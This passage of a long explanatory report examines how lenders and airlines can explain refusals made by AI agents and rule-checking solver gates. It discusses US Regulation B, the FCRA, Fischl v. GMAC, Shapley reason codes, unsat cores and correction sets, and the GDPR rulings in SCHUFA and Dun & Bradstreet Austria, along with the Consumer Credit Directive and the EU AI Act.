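The software that Kang and colleagues built removes blocked actions from the conversation record, so they appear only in the gate's own log. Someone who read only the transcript would see a customer ask to cancel and an agent refuse, with no sign of the gate's check. Gate errors also matter, because the gates that Reddy and colleagues tested let an action through if the gate crashes.

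The most important entry for the ill customer would be "insurance: not checked". To produce it, the software needs a list of the lookups her request required. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates such requirements from procedural manuals. A language model reads selected parts of a manual and lists the tool calls that an agent must or must not make, and in what order. It separately writes a model of the procedure in those parts. A solver then searches for sequences of calls that one allows and the other forbids, so that the system can correct these mismatches. *MANTRA* was built for benchmarks, where the designers set the facts of each task in advance, so an airline would have to adapt it for live requests.

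To cover refusals without a proposed action, a company could treat refusing as an action and require the agent to call a refusal tool. The gate would allow the refusal only if lookups had ruled out every ground for cancelling. For the ill customer, it would block the refusal until the agent had opened the insurance record. The agent could still turn someone away in ordinary text, so the company would also need to check its messages. Kang and colleagues note that their gate could run on every turn of a conversation, though this would require more calls to the second model.

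Choices among permitted actions are harder to explain, because a log can list the agent's options but can't show why it preferred one. The company could remove the choice by writing a rule that the gate could check, for example that the agent must offer the business-class upgrade either to every customer who qualifies or to nobody.

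## Credit refusals in the United States

If the lender with three rules is American, it must give a refused applicant an adverse-action notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed the act in 1974 to outlaw lending discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress added other grounds, including race and age, and required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and publishes an official interpretation of them.

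### What a lender has to send

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A notice of refusal must be in writing and state the action taken, the lender's name and address, and the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also include a standard passage on discrimination and either give specific reasons for the refusal or explain how to get them. An applicant who asks for the reasons within 60 days must receive them within 30 days of the request. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may provide all of this orally, and looser rules apply to larger businesses seeking credit.

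A lender that gives reasons only on request may write them three months after the refusal. By then the lender may have changed its policy, and the applicant may have paid off a loan. Running a solver on the new rules and the new file would produce a post-hoc reason, so the lender has to keep the rules and file it used for the refusal.

The reasons must be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender may not simply say that it relied on its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score on its scoring system. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

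- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor.
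- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see, such as the age of a car.

These requirements mostly concern explaining a refusal, not justifying it. The lender doesn't have to show that 43% is a sensible debt limit, or even disclose that limit, but it must report what it considered. A proof that the applicant fails the debt rule (R1) is therefore not enough, because the rule must also have played a part in the refusal.

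### Fischl v. GMAC

A reason can be arguably true and still be too vague. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a finance company's refusal to lend Terry Fischl $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. The company, GMAC, had obtained his credit report before refusing. Its credit supervisor thought that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as those for the car. In its form letter, GMAC told him only that "credit references are insufficient".

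The trial court ruled for GMAC partly because that phrase resembled an entry on a sample checklist from the Federal Reserve Board, which was then in charge of Regulation B. The appeals court reversed the decision, finding the phrase "misleading, or at best excessively vague" because several factors had contributed to the refusal. A GMAC employee had acknowledged at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl couldn't tell what to improve or whether GMAC had relied on a mistake. His credit report wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as a past one and an account in good standing as a credit inquiry. GMAC staff gave him better reasons when he phoned, but the court held that this did not make up for the letter.

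The court did not require GMAC to disclose its thresholds. It quoted the Board's guidance that "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, so GMAC could probably have complied by naming the length of the applicant's credit history and the size of the loan compared with his existing obligations.

It also quoted the Board's warning against ticking the nearest entry on the checklist. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". By the same reasoning, a letter to the nurse who had recently changed jobs could list "length of time in current job" but not "lack of stable employment".

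### The loan with three failed rules

The applicant for the loan had debt payments of 48% of income, a credit score of 605 and eight months in her job with no co-signer, so she failed all three rules. Regulation B would treat these possible reasons very differently:

| Reason in the letter | Likely result under Regulation B |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet rule R1 of our lending policy" | Insufficient, because it only cites the lender's policy |
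| "Debt payments compared with income" | Specific, but complete only if no other principal reason applied |
| "Debt payments compared with income; credit score; length of time in current job" | Covers all three failures, although "credit score" may need more detail |
| No reason, because no permit policy covered the request | Insufficient |

The second letter, which gives only the debt reason, is complete if the software tests R1 first and stops as soon as an applicant fails. The software then never checks her credit score or job, so adding those reasons would make the letter inaccurate. But if the software tests all three rules, as Cedar would with three forbid policies, each failure was enough on its own for the refusal. It would then be hard to argue that only one was a principal reason, especially since three reasons are well within the guidance.

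"Actually considered" makes sense for a loan officer or a scorecard but has no settled meaning for a solver's search. A solver receives all the statements together and can return "unsat" as soon as it finds any contradiction, perhaps after working through parts of several rules. The safer reading is that the lender considered every rule it gave to the solver, so it should name at least one factor from each minimal core. A lender that reports only the core returned by a deletion algorithm risks omitting principal reasons.

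Testing the rules one at a time avoids this problem, but the applicant might learn of each failed rule only through a separate refusal. The interpretation seems to allow this. Under it, a lender that scores applications first and passes only the successful ones to a person needs to give reasons only from the stage that the applicant failed. The interpretation also doesn't specify an order for the stages.

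The guidance on four reasons is hard to apply to rules that need more than four facts. Under the policy that refuses anyone with five of ten warning signs, every minimal core contains five facts, so a letter listing four signs would give fewer than the refusal required. Four is not a legal maximum, so the lender could list all ten, but the applicant might not know which to address first.

A missing fact may not be a valid reason for refusal. Suppose the applicant left the co-signer question blank, and the gate treated this as "no co-signer". If she also fails the debt and credit-score rules, the lender has enough information to refuse her, and the interpretation does not allow it to give missing information as the reason. If she passes both rules and the blank is the only obstacle, the lender could write to ask her for the information, or refuse the application as incomplete. She would learn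 more from either response than from a letter giving her time in the job as the reason.

The credit-score rule raises a separate problem because the solver treats 605 as a plain fact, so the core can't show what lowered the score. Under Regulation B, it is insufficient for a letter to say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score on "the creditor's credit scoring system". If the lender calculated the 605 itself, giving "credit score" as the reason would probably be insufficient too. The regulation's wording is less clear if the lender bought the score from another company. The score was the factor that the lender considered, but naming it would tell the applicant no more about her record than the kind of letter the regulation forbids.

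### When an agent or a gate refuses

Regulation B distinguishes scoring systems, which must be derived from data and statistically sound, from "judgmental" systems. Hand-written rules and an AI agent's free-form assessment would both seem to be judgmental. For judgmental systems, the official interpretation says that reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If an agent decides alone, there is no such person, and the nearest equivalent would be the information the agent looked up. A log can show what that information was, but not which item led the agent to refuse.

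The guidance on combined systems is more useful here. If a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgment, its reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. A lender that applied the same principle to an agent and a gate would get these results:

- If the agent proposed to approve the loan and the gate blocked it, the reasons come from the gate's rules.
- If the agent refused without proposing anything, the reasons come from the agent's own assessment.
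- If neither settled the case alone and the lender relied on both, the reasons come from both.

Suppose the agent refused because it misread the applicant's job title, and the lender later ran the solver and found that her debt payments were too high. The debt reason is true, but it wouldn't satisfy the principle because it is post hoc. Under the existing guidance, a lender can't report the wrong component just because the scoring system also considered it. Regulation B thus appears to rule out a sound reason that isn't faithful.

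### The Fair Credit Reporting Act notice

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers lenders that refuse credit wholly or partly because of a report from a credit bureau. The lender must tell the applicant that it used the report and identify the bureau, which allows the applicant to ask what is in her file. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

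Lenders can send both notices in one letter, but neither replaces the other. According to the CFPB, telling an applicant that the lender used her credit report does not satisfy ECOA, and neither does listing the factors that lowered her score. The loan applicant might therefore receive one list of the lender's reasons (debt payments, credit score and time in the job) and another of what lowered her score, perhaps late payments and heavy use of credit cards. The second list partly explains the score of 605, which the solver leaves unexplained, but the CFPB doesn't say in its interpretation whether the two lists together make "credit score" specific enough for ECOA.

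An unsat core is a poor basis for deciding whether to send the FCRA notice. Suppose the lender took the debt and credit-score figures from a credit report, and the applicant supplied her job details. If deletion leaves only the job core, a program that checks the core for credit-report data will find none and skip the notice, even though the solver may have reached its result through one of the other two rules.

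*Fischl* shows that the duty can also apply when a report contains nothing negative. The trial court had reasoned that GMAC refused Fischl because his report lacked evidence that he could sustain high monthly payments. The Fifth Circuit held that this was still a decision based partly on the report, so GMAC was wrong to mark that part of its form "disclosure inapplicable". A derivation trace that records the source of every fact would be a better guide than the core to whether the duty applies, as long as it also records searches that found nothing.

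### Choosing reasons from a credit score

A scoring system seldom refuses anyone because of a single factor, so the lender needs a way to decide which factors were the main ones. The interpretation describes two acceptable methods. Both compare an applicant's points for each factor with an average, and select the factors on which she fell furthest behind. One uses the average for people who passed or narrowly passed; more exactly, people whose total was at or slightly above the minimum. The other uses the average for all applicants. For example, a scorecard might give these points:

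| Factor | Applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Use of available credit | 20 | 30 | 34 |

The first method gives shortfalls of 8 points for payment history, 15 for length of credit history and 10 for use of available credit, so a letter with two reasons would name the last two. The second gives 25, 18 and 14, so the letter would name payment history and length of credit history. Both letters comply with Regulation B, so one refusal can have more than one correct list of principal reasons. The regulation also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

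Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. This isn't true of many machine-learning models, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for such models, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes and criticizes the method.

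The method uses Shapley values, a technique for dividing a total among several contributors. The lender first groups related inputs into factors that it can name in a letter, and chooses the profile of an approved applicant as a reference. It then changes the factors from the reference values to the refused applicant's values, one at a time, and records how much each change raises the score. Here a higher score means a higher risk of default. Because the order can matter, the method averages over every possible order:

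share of factor *g* = average over all orders of (score after changing *g* − score before changing *g*)

The shares add up to the full difference between the applicant and the reference, and the letter names the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilization (use of available credit) together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The applicant's score is therefore 9.5 above the reference. In half of all possible orders of changing the factors, the short history changes before utilization and is assigned 0. In the other half, it changes after utilization and is assigned all 4. Its average share is therefore 2, as is utilization's.

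| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction in score if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would lower the applicant's score more. If the utilization figure were a mistake, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

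Ranking the factors by the last column does not work in every case. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is assigned any responsibility for it. The same problem arises with the loan that failed three rules. Fixing only the applicant's debt, credit score or job situation would not change the refusal, so the last column would show zero for all three. Shapley values would more sensibly give each a third of the responsibility, but a lender giving only two reasons in its letter would have to choose arbitrarily which one to omit.

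They conclude that the law doesn't settle how to treat such interactions. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the notice is also meant to help applicants find errors and improve their position. They argue more definitely that the reference profile should be close to the standard for approval, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, although its published example uses a favorable one, at the 75th percentile of each input.

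### Whether cores or correction sets do better

Cores and correction sets take the cutoff for approval into account, which the Shapley shares in this example do not. Suppose each of the four factors can have only the applicant's value or the reference value. The lender refuses anyone whose score is more than a certain amount above the reference, and the solver finds these sets:

| Refusal above | Minimal cores | Correction sets |
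|---|---|---|
| 6 | {history, utilization, delinquency}, {history, utilization, inquiries} | {history}, {utilization}, {delinquency, inquiries} |
| 5 | {delinquency, inquiries}, {history, utilization, delinquency}, {history, utilization, inquiries} | {delinquency, inquiries}, {history, delinquency}, {history, inquiries}, {utilization, delinquency}, {utilization, inquiries} |

The Shapley letter would name delinquency and inquiries, which together add only 5.5. The cutoff is 6, so they could not have caused the refusal by themselves. The correction sets identify history and utilization, which the letter would omit. These factors are in both cores, and correcting either one would lower the score to 5.5 and lead to approval.

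With a cutoff of 5, delinquency and inquiries are enough for a refusal and form the shortest core, so the Shapley letter looks much better. No single correction would now lead to approval. The Shapley shares are the same at both cutoffs, even though the applicant's options are quite different.

Correction sets also work for the loan with three failed rules, where no single change would have any effect. They are clearly better than either ranking for an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

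They are less suitable as a complete method for choosing principal reasons. In the example with four factors, every factor is in at least one core at both cutoffs, so naming them all would give four reasons. With twenty factors, the lender would still need to rank them. It could prefer factors from the smallest correction sets, which would select history and utilization at a cutoff of 6. But a factor that is easy to reverse did not necessarily contribute most to the refusal, and Regulation B doesn't specify whether ease of reversal or contribution makes a reason "principal".

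Designers can also break the rules by telling the solver to ignore facts that an applicant can't change, which they might do to produce practical advice. If the lender automatically refuses minors, the reasons would then omit the applicant's age, which the interpretation specifically requires the lender to disclose. The lender could use the same formulas for both reasons and advice, but it would have to compute the reasons with every relevant fact included and prepare the advice separately.

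Listing every core suits a lender with a few written rules, but Shapley values may remain more workable for a large model. A lender with a large model could at least test whether the factors in its letter would have been enough for the refusal, and reconsider the letter if not.

### Changes since 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published two circulars on the reasons lenders must give when they use algorithms to refuse credit. Shanklin and colleagues describe the 2022 circular as confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders that they could not rely on its sample checklist if the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough.

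The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it would issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The legal duty did not change, because circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements (CFPB, *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*). *Fischl* had reached much the same conclusion as the bureau about the checklist forty years earlier.

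In the same notice, the bureau said it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require. Other federal regulators and the states still have powers over lenders, and applicants can sue, as Fischl did. Lenders also need to check state law, including Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

In April 2026 the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended Regulation B but left its section on notices unchanged. It mainly removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because it fell much harder on a protected group. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations had already challenged them in court with a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*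 (2026).

Researchers and regulators will also find it harder to compare lenders' reasons for refusing small-business loans. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* notes that a separate May 2026 rule removed the reasons for denial from the data lenders must collect on these loans. A business that is refused credit can still get the reasons for its own case.

The end of the effects test limits what an applicant can do with an accurate reason. If she learns that the lender refused her because of the job rule, R3, she might object that it disadvantages women returning from parental leave. Under the amended regulation, that effect alone would not make R3 unlawful. She would have to show that the lender designed or applied the rule intending to disadvantage women. If the loan were a mortgage, she might still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to allow claims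 based on effects.

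## Automated decisions about individuals in European law

If the lender with three rules is in the European Union, an applicant it refuses usually has to ask for an explanation, because the GDPR does not require the lender to send reasons with every refusal. Her right to an explanation depends partly on how much of the decision the lender left to software.

### What the GDPR provides

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) quoted and interpreted the main provisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025):

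- Articles 13 and 14 concern what an organization must tell people when it obtains their data. If it makes automated decisions, it has to include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.
- Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data.
- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.
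- Recital 71, in the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. It is less clear whether a refused airline refund would count.

The word "explanation" appears only in the recital, and recitals guide the reading of a law but do not create rights by themselves. For years scholars disagreed about whether people could get only general information about a system or whether Articles 13 to 15 supported a right to an explanation of an individual decision. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that France and Hungary avoided the problem by writing such a right into their own laws. According to Górski, however, the Amsterdam court of appeal required a company to disclose only the overall weights in its system,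 not how they had worked in the individual case, and an Austrian court took a similar view.

The CJEU first had to decide who owes the explanation when one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan. In February 2025, it settled the main question by holding that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation".

### SCHUFA and the outside credit score

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, a bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court disagreed in December 2023. As Górski explains, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this rule, the agency could refuse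 to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling could help the loan applicant learn what lowered her credit score to 605, which the solver does not explain. Under R2, the lender rejects everyone with a score below 620, so if an agency supplied the score, the lender probably draws strongly on it. The applicant could then ask the agency to explain the score and the lender to explain the rest of the decision.

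The same reasoning might cover a company that sells pass-or-fail checks. Suppose a lender sends its applicants' files to such a company and refuses everyone who fails. A court would have to extend the ruling, because SCHUFA returned a probability and this company returns a yes or a no. The court would have good reason to extend it, since the same gap in legal protection would open if the company could say that only the lender decides.

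Article 22 probably also applies if a lender's clerk signs every refusal but never departs from the gate's result. If the clerk reviews the whole file and decides independently, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the GDPR no longer clearly entitles the applicant to an explanation of the logic.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In Case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to add anything to what it had already told her. This included, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

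In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The agency still added nothing, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

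The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check, because the score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit.

The CJEU took a different approach from the expert and held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The judges chose this wording partly by comparing translations of the GDPR, since the Czech and Polish words for "logic" can mean "procedure" and "principles". They also relied on the right's purpose, which is to let people contest automated decisions. People cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons.

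The explanation has to let CK understand which of her personal data the agency used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges added that the Vienna court might accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

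The word "actually" is probably the most important one in the ruling for solvers. The judges said that if the agency's real profile of CK differed from the score it had sent her, the agency would have to explain the difference. A clear description of a calculation that had not led to the refusal would not satisfy Article 15. The ruling therefore appears to exclude post-hoc reasons, as US credit law does.

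### Four solver outputs

Suppose a gate tested the loan applicant's file against all three rules and blocked the loan automatically, and she then asked for an explanation. The lender could send her any of these:

| Output | What she would receive | Likely result under the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The formulas | The lender's rules and her data in solver notation | Insufficient, because few applicants could read them |
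| A rule citation | "Refused under R1, the debt limit" | Insufficient, because it does not show which of her data the lender used or how |
| One core, in words | "Your debt payments are 48% of your income and our limit is 43%" | Clear but incomplete, because it omits her credit score and job |
| A correction set, with amounts | The changes to her debt, credit score and job that would have removed every conflict | Closest to the judges' suggestion, but incomplete without a description of the procedure |

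Formulas can still be useful after the ruling, because the judges objected to explanations that people cannot understand, not to mathematics as such. The lender could translate three short rules into plain sentences and include them in its explanation, but this would not work for a policy with hundreds of rules.

Sending all three minimal cores would supply the missing grounds. But cores and correction sets also leave out data that did not count against the applicant. Suppose a fourth rule requires her to live in the country where the lender operates, and she does. Her address does not conflict with approving the loan, so it appears in no minimal core or correction set. The lender still used it, and she is entitled to know that. The lender therefore needs a list of the gate's inputs as well as the solver's explanation of the conflict.

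A correction set can also give the applicant too much assurance. If her data had met every rule, the gate would have allowed the loan, but an agent with discretion might still have refused it. Unless the lender's software approves everyone who passes the rules, the lender cannot say that she would have got the loan.

If it does, a short letter could cover everything:

"We used your income, debts, credit score, address and time in your current job, and whether you have a co-signer. A program checked these against four lending rules, all of which you had to meet. You did not meet three of them. You would have got the loan if your debt payments had been at most 43% of your income instead of 48%, your credit score had been at least 620 instead of 605, and you had either been in your job for 12 months instead of eight or had a co-signer."

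The letter omits the derivation trace, which would be too detailed to serve as the explanation. The applicant may still need parts of it, such as the individual debts behind the 48%. The CJEU noted that people can check the accuracy of their data under the general right of access in Article 15, so she could request those figures separately.

### How different data would have changed the result

The last sentence of that letter is a counterfactual explanation. Such explanations are attractive in data protection law because a company can give them without publishing its model. The CJEU endorsed the idea only cautiously. It said that the Vienna court could accept counterfactual information for profiling like CK's, but did not say which changes a company has to describe.

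That choice affects how informative the explanation is. The lender could truthfully tell the loan applicant that no single change would have led to approval, but she would learn almost nothing. She would learn more from a correction set, but the lender should also state how much each item would have to change, because the judges referred to the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

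With a complex scoring model, the company may have far more counterfactuals to choose from, as Bordt and colleagues found, and the ruling does not specify how to choose among them.

In CK's case, the expert's examples of the data used to assess her included her date of birth, address and sex. Counterfactuals designed as practical advice would leave out age and sex, but if a different date of birth would have got her the phone contract, that might be what she wanted to challenge. An explanation under Article 15 is mainly meant to help people contest a decision, so the search for counterfactuals should include every personal fact the system used.

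There may be no reliable counterfactual for an AI agent that decides without a gate. The company can change one fact and run the agent again, but the agent might answer differently even with the same facts. The company would need many runs to show that the changed fact made the difference, and would still have only an estimate.

### Trade secrets

The lender may object that a letter with the figures 43% and 620 reveals its lending policy. A competitor could reconstruct the rules from a few such letters. Under the CJEU's ruling, a lender that thinks an explanation would disclose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant receives. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because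 each case needs its own assessment.

Solver output suits this procedure because, if the lender kept the rules and the file, the authority could rerun the check and compare the result with the letter. It could also list all the minimal cores to find out whether the lender's choice of deletion order had kept the job rule out of its letters.

The authority would find it harder to check a refusal that an agent made without a gate. It could read the log of the agent's lookups and messages, but rerunning the agent would not show why it refused the first time.

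### What legal experts thought of AI explanations

State and colleagues studied how people with legal expertise judge explanations under the GDPR. They constructed a case in which a bank uses an opaque model to decide on credit applications, and recruited academics and professionals who work on AI and law. The participants saw several types of explanation, including some that gave each input a Shapley value and others that described similar applicants who had received a different decision. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires, conducted six interviews and sorted the answers by theme.

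The participants found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The study identified no method that clearly complied with the GDPR. Participants tended to judge compliance by whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights, which is close to the test the CJEU adopted. The researchers also raised the problem that a bank and an applicant may want different things from an explanation.

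Nine questionnaires are too few to show what lawyers in general think. The participants were experts rather than refused applicants, and they didn't see solver output. A core in plain words would probably be easier to understand than a list of Shapley values, but a single core might leave out almost as much information.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski draws a stronger conclusion from similar problems. He argues that lenders who pass technical explanations on to consumers create a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies on paper but the applicant is no better able to act. He wants lenders to give a legal justification as well.

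He thinks that EU law already supports this. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives applicants a right to an explanation of the logic of automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. He reads the references to significance and effects as requiring a lender to explain more than how the model transformed the data. He also compares a bank to a judge who consults an expert witness. The judge cannot justify a ruling merely by writing that the expert decided the case, so a bank should not be able to justify a refusal just by citing a credit agency's score.

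A solver's proof can provide part of such a justification. Górski suggests a similar approach, in which a language model could write the justifications with support from a layer of logical rules, because the model might otherwise present false information as fact. He describes this as research in progress and reports no results.

Other parts of the justification have to come from elsewhere:

| What the applicant may ask | What would answer it |
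|---|---|
| Did I fail your rule, on the facts you had? | The solver's proof |
| Were the facts right? | Payslips, loan statements and credit records |
| Why is the limit 43%? | The lender's evidence on repayment, or a legal requirement |
| Should you have used this information at all? | A legal assessment of its relevance |

Article 18(3) of the directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the credit. A solver could check that a lender used only items from an approved list, but not whether an applicant's postcode, for example, belongs on that list for a €500 loan. European data protection authorities have also recommended that companies explain why they consider each category of data pertinent.

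Górski is persuasive about what applicants need, but his comparison with judges only partly holds. If lenders, like judges, didn't have to report how they reached their decisions, a lender could send a sound justification whatever had caused the refusal. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rules that out, because the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. A justification can therefore add to that explanation but can't replace it. When a gate blocks a loan under a written rule, one statement can both explain and justify the refusal.

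### The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act

The Consumer Credit Directive and the EU's AI Act each contain their own right to an explanation. They differ from the GDPR in how much automation they require:

| Law | When the right applies | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
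| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if it has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

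EU countries have had to apply the directive through their national laws since 20 November 2026. It covers the applicant whose file a clerk reviewed after the gate checked it, because the assessment still involved automated processing. Consumers can also express their view and ask the lender to review the decision. Górski regards the GDPR as an important guide to the directive because their wording is so similar. Courts will therefore probably use *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to interpret "logic" in the directive too.

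Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, which the directive already covers. That seems right for most consumer loans. But the directive protects consumers, so a self-employed builder who borrows to buy a van for work might still need Article 86, especially if a person made the final decision, since Article 15 would then not clearly help.

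If Article 86 does apply, a core would supply some of the main elements of the decision but little about the role of the AI system. To explain that role, the lender would need the log of what the agent and the gate each did. A lender with no agent might argue that Article 86 does not apply to its gate. The preamble to the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but includes some systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. A solver that checks hand-written rules has features of both.

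The starting date for Article 86 is also uncertain. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, a regulation amending it came into force on 27 July 2026. For high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Another law firm, COBALT, lists creditworthiness assessment among these uses.

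Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not directly cover it. But Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. A lender could therefore argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The lender's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them is also postponed, so for now an applicant may not know to ask for an explanation.

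### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The AI Act amendments came from proposals that the European Commission made in November 2025. The Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR, but those changes are not yet law. The national governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

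The Commission has proposed changing the contract exception in Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in credit and employment. An early draft from the governments appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restated people's right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble kept the Commission's point about contracts.

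Another proposal may matter more to an applicant who wants an explanation. EDRi warned that, under the Commission's version, companies could refuse, delay or charge for an access request that was not exclusively about data protection. A lender might use this against someone who wanted the explanation in order to challenge a loan refusal. The June draft would instead require a company to show that the person had an abusive intention, for example because they offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. This requirement would make access much easier for an ordinary applicant than the Commission's version would.

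### Enforcement since the ruling

Authorities can fine companies under the existing rules. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company that had automatically refused credit card applications and failed to explain the refusals adequately to customers who asked. Górski credits Berlin's authority as the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

A lender that checks applications against written rules should find it easier to avoid such a fine than one that uses an opaque model, provided it keeps the inputs and results of each check. But a fine for a missing explanation does not reverse the refusal of a credit card. An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong still has to contest it under Article 22, and if she suffered harm because the company broke the GDPR, she can claim compensation in court.

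## Decisions by public authorities

A person who contests a public authority's decision can argue that the authority misapplied its rules, as a loan applicant might argue against a lender, but also that it had no power to decide as it did. Courts use the authority's reasons to judge both arguments. Administrative law therefore has its own duties to give reasons, which apply whether or not the authority uses software. A solver can help meet some of these duties, for example by proving that a benefits claimant's income is above the limit. A proof is much less useful when the rule depends on somebody's judgment.

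### A benefit that depends on "good cause"

Suppose an agency pays a monthly benefit to people on low incomes. Under its rules, anyone who leaves a job loses the benefit unless she had good cause to leave. One recipient resigned from a warehouse after her employer moved her to night shifts. She has a six-year-old son and nobody to look after him at night, and she explained this on the agency's form. The solver receives four statements:

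- Rule: if the agency pays the benefit, the recipient did not leave a job or had good cause to leave it
- Fact 1: she left a job
- Fact 2: she did not have good cause
- Proposed action: the agency pays the benefit

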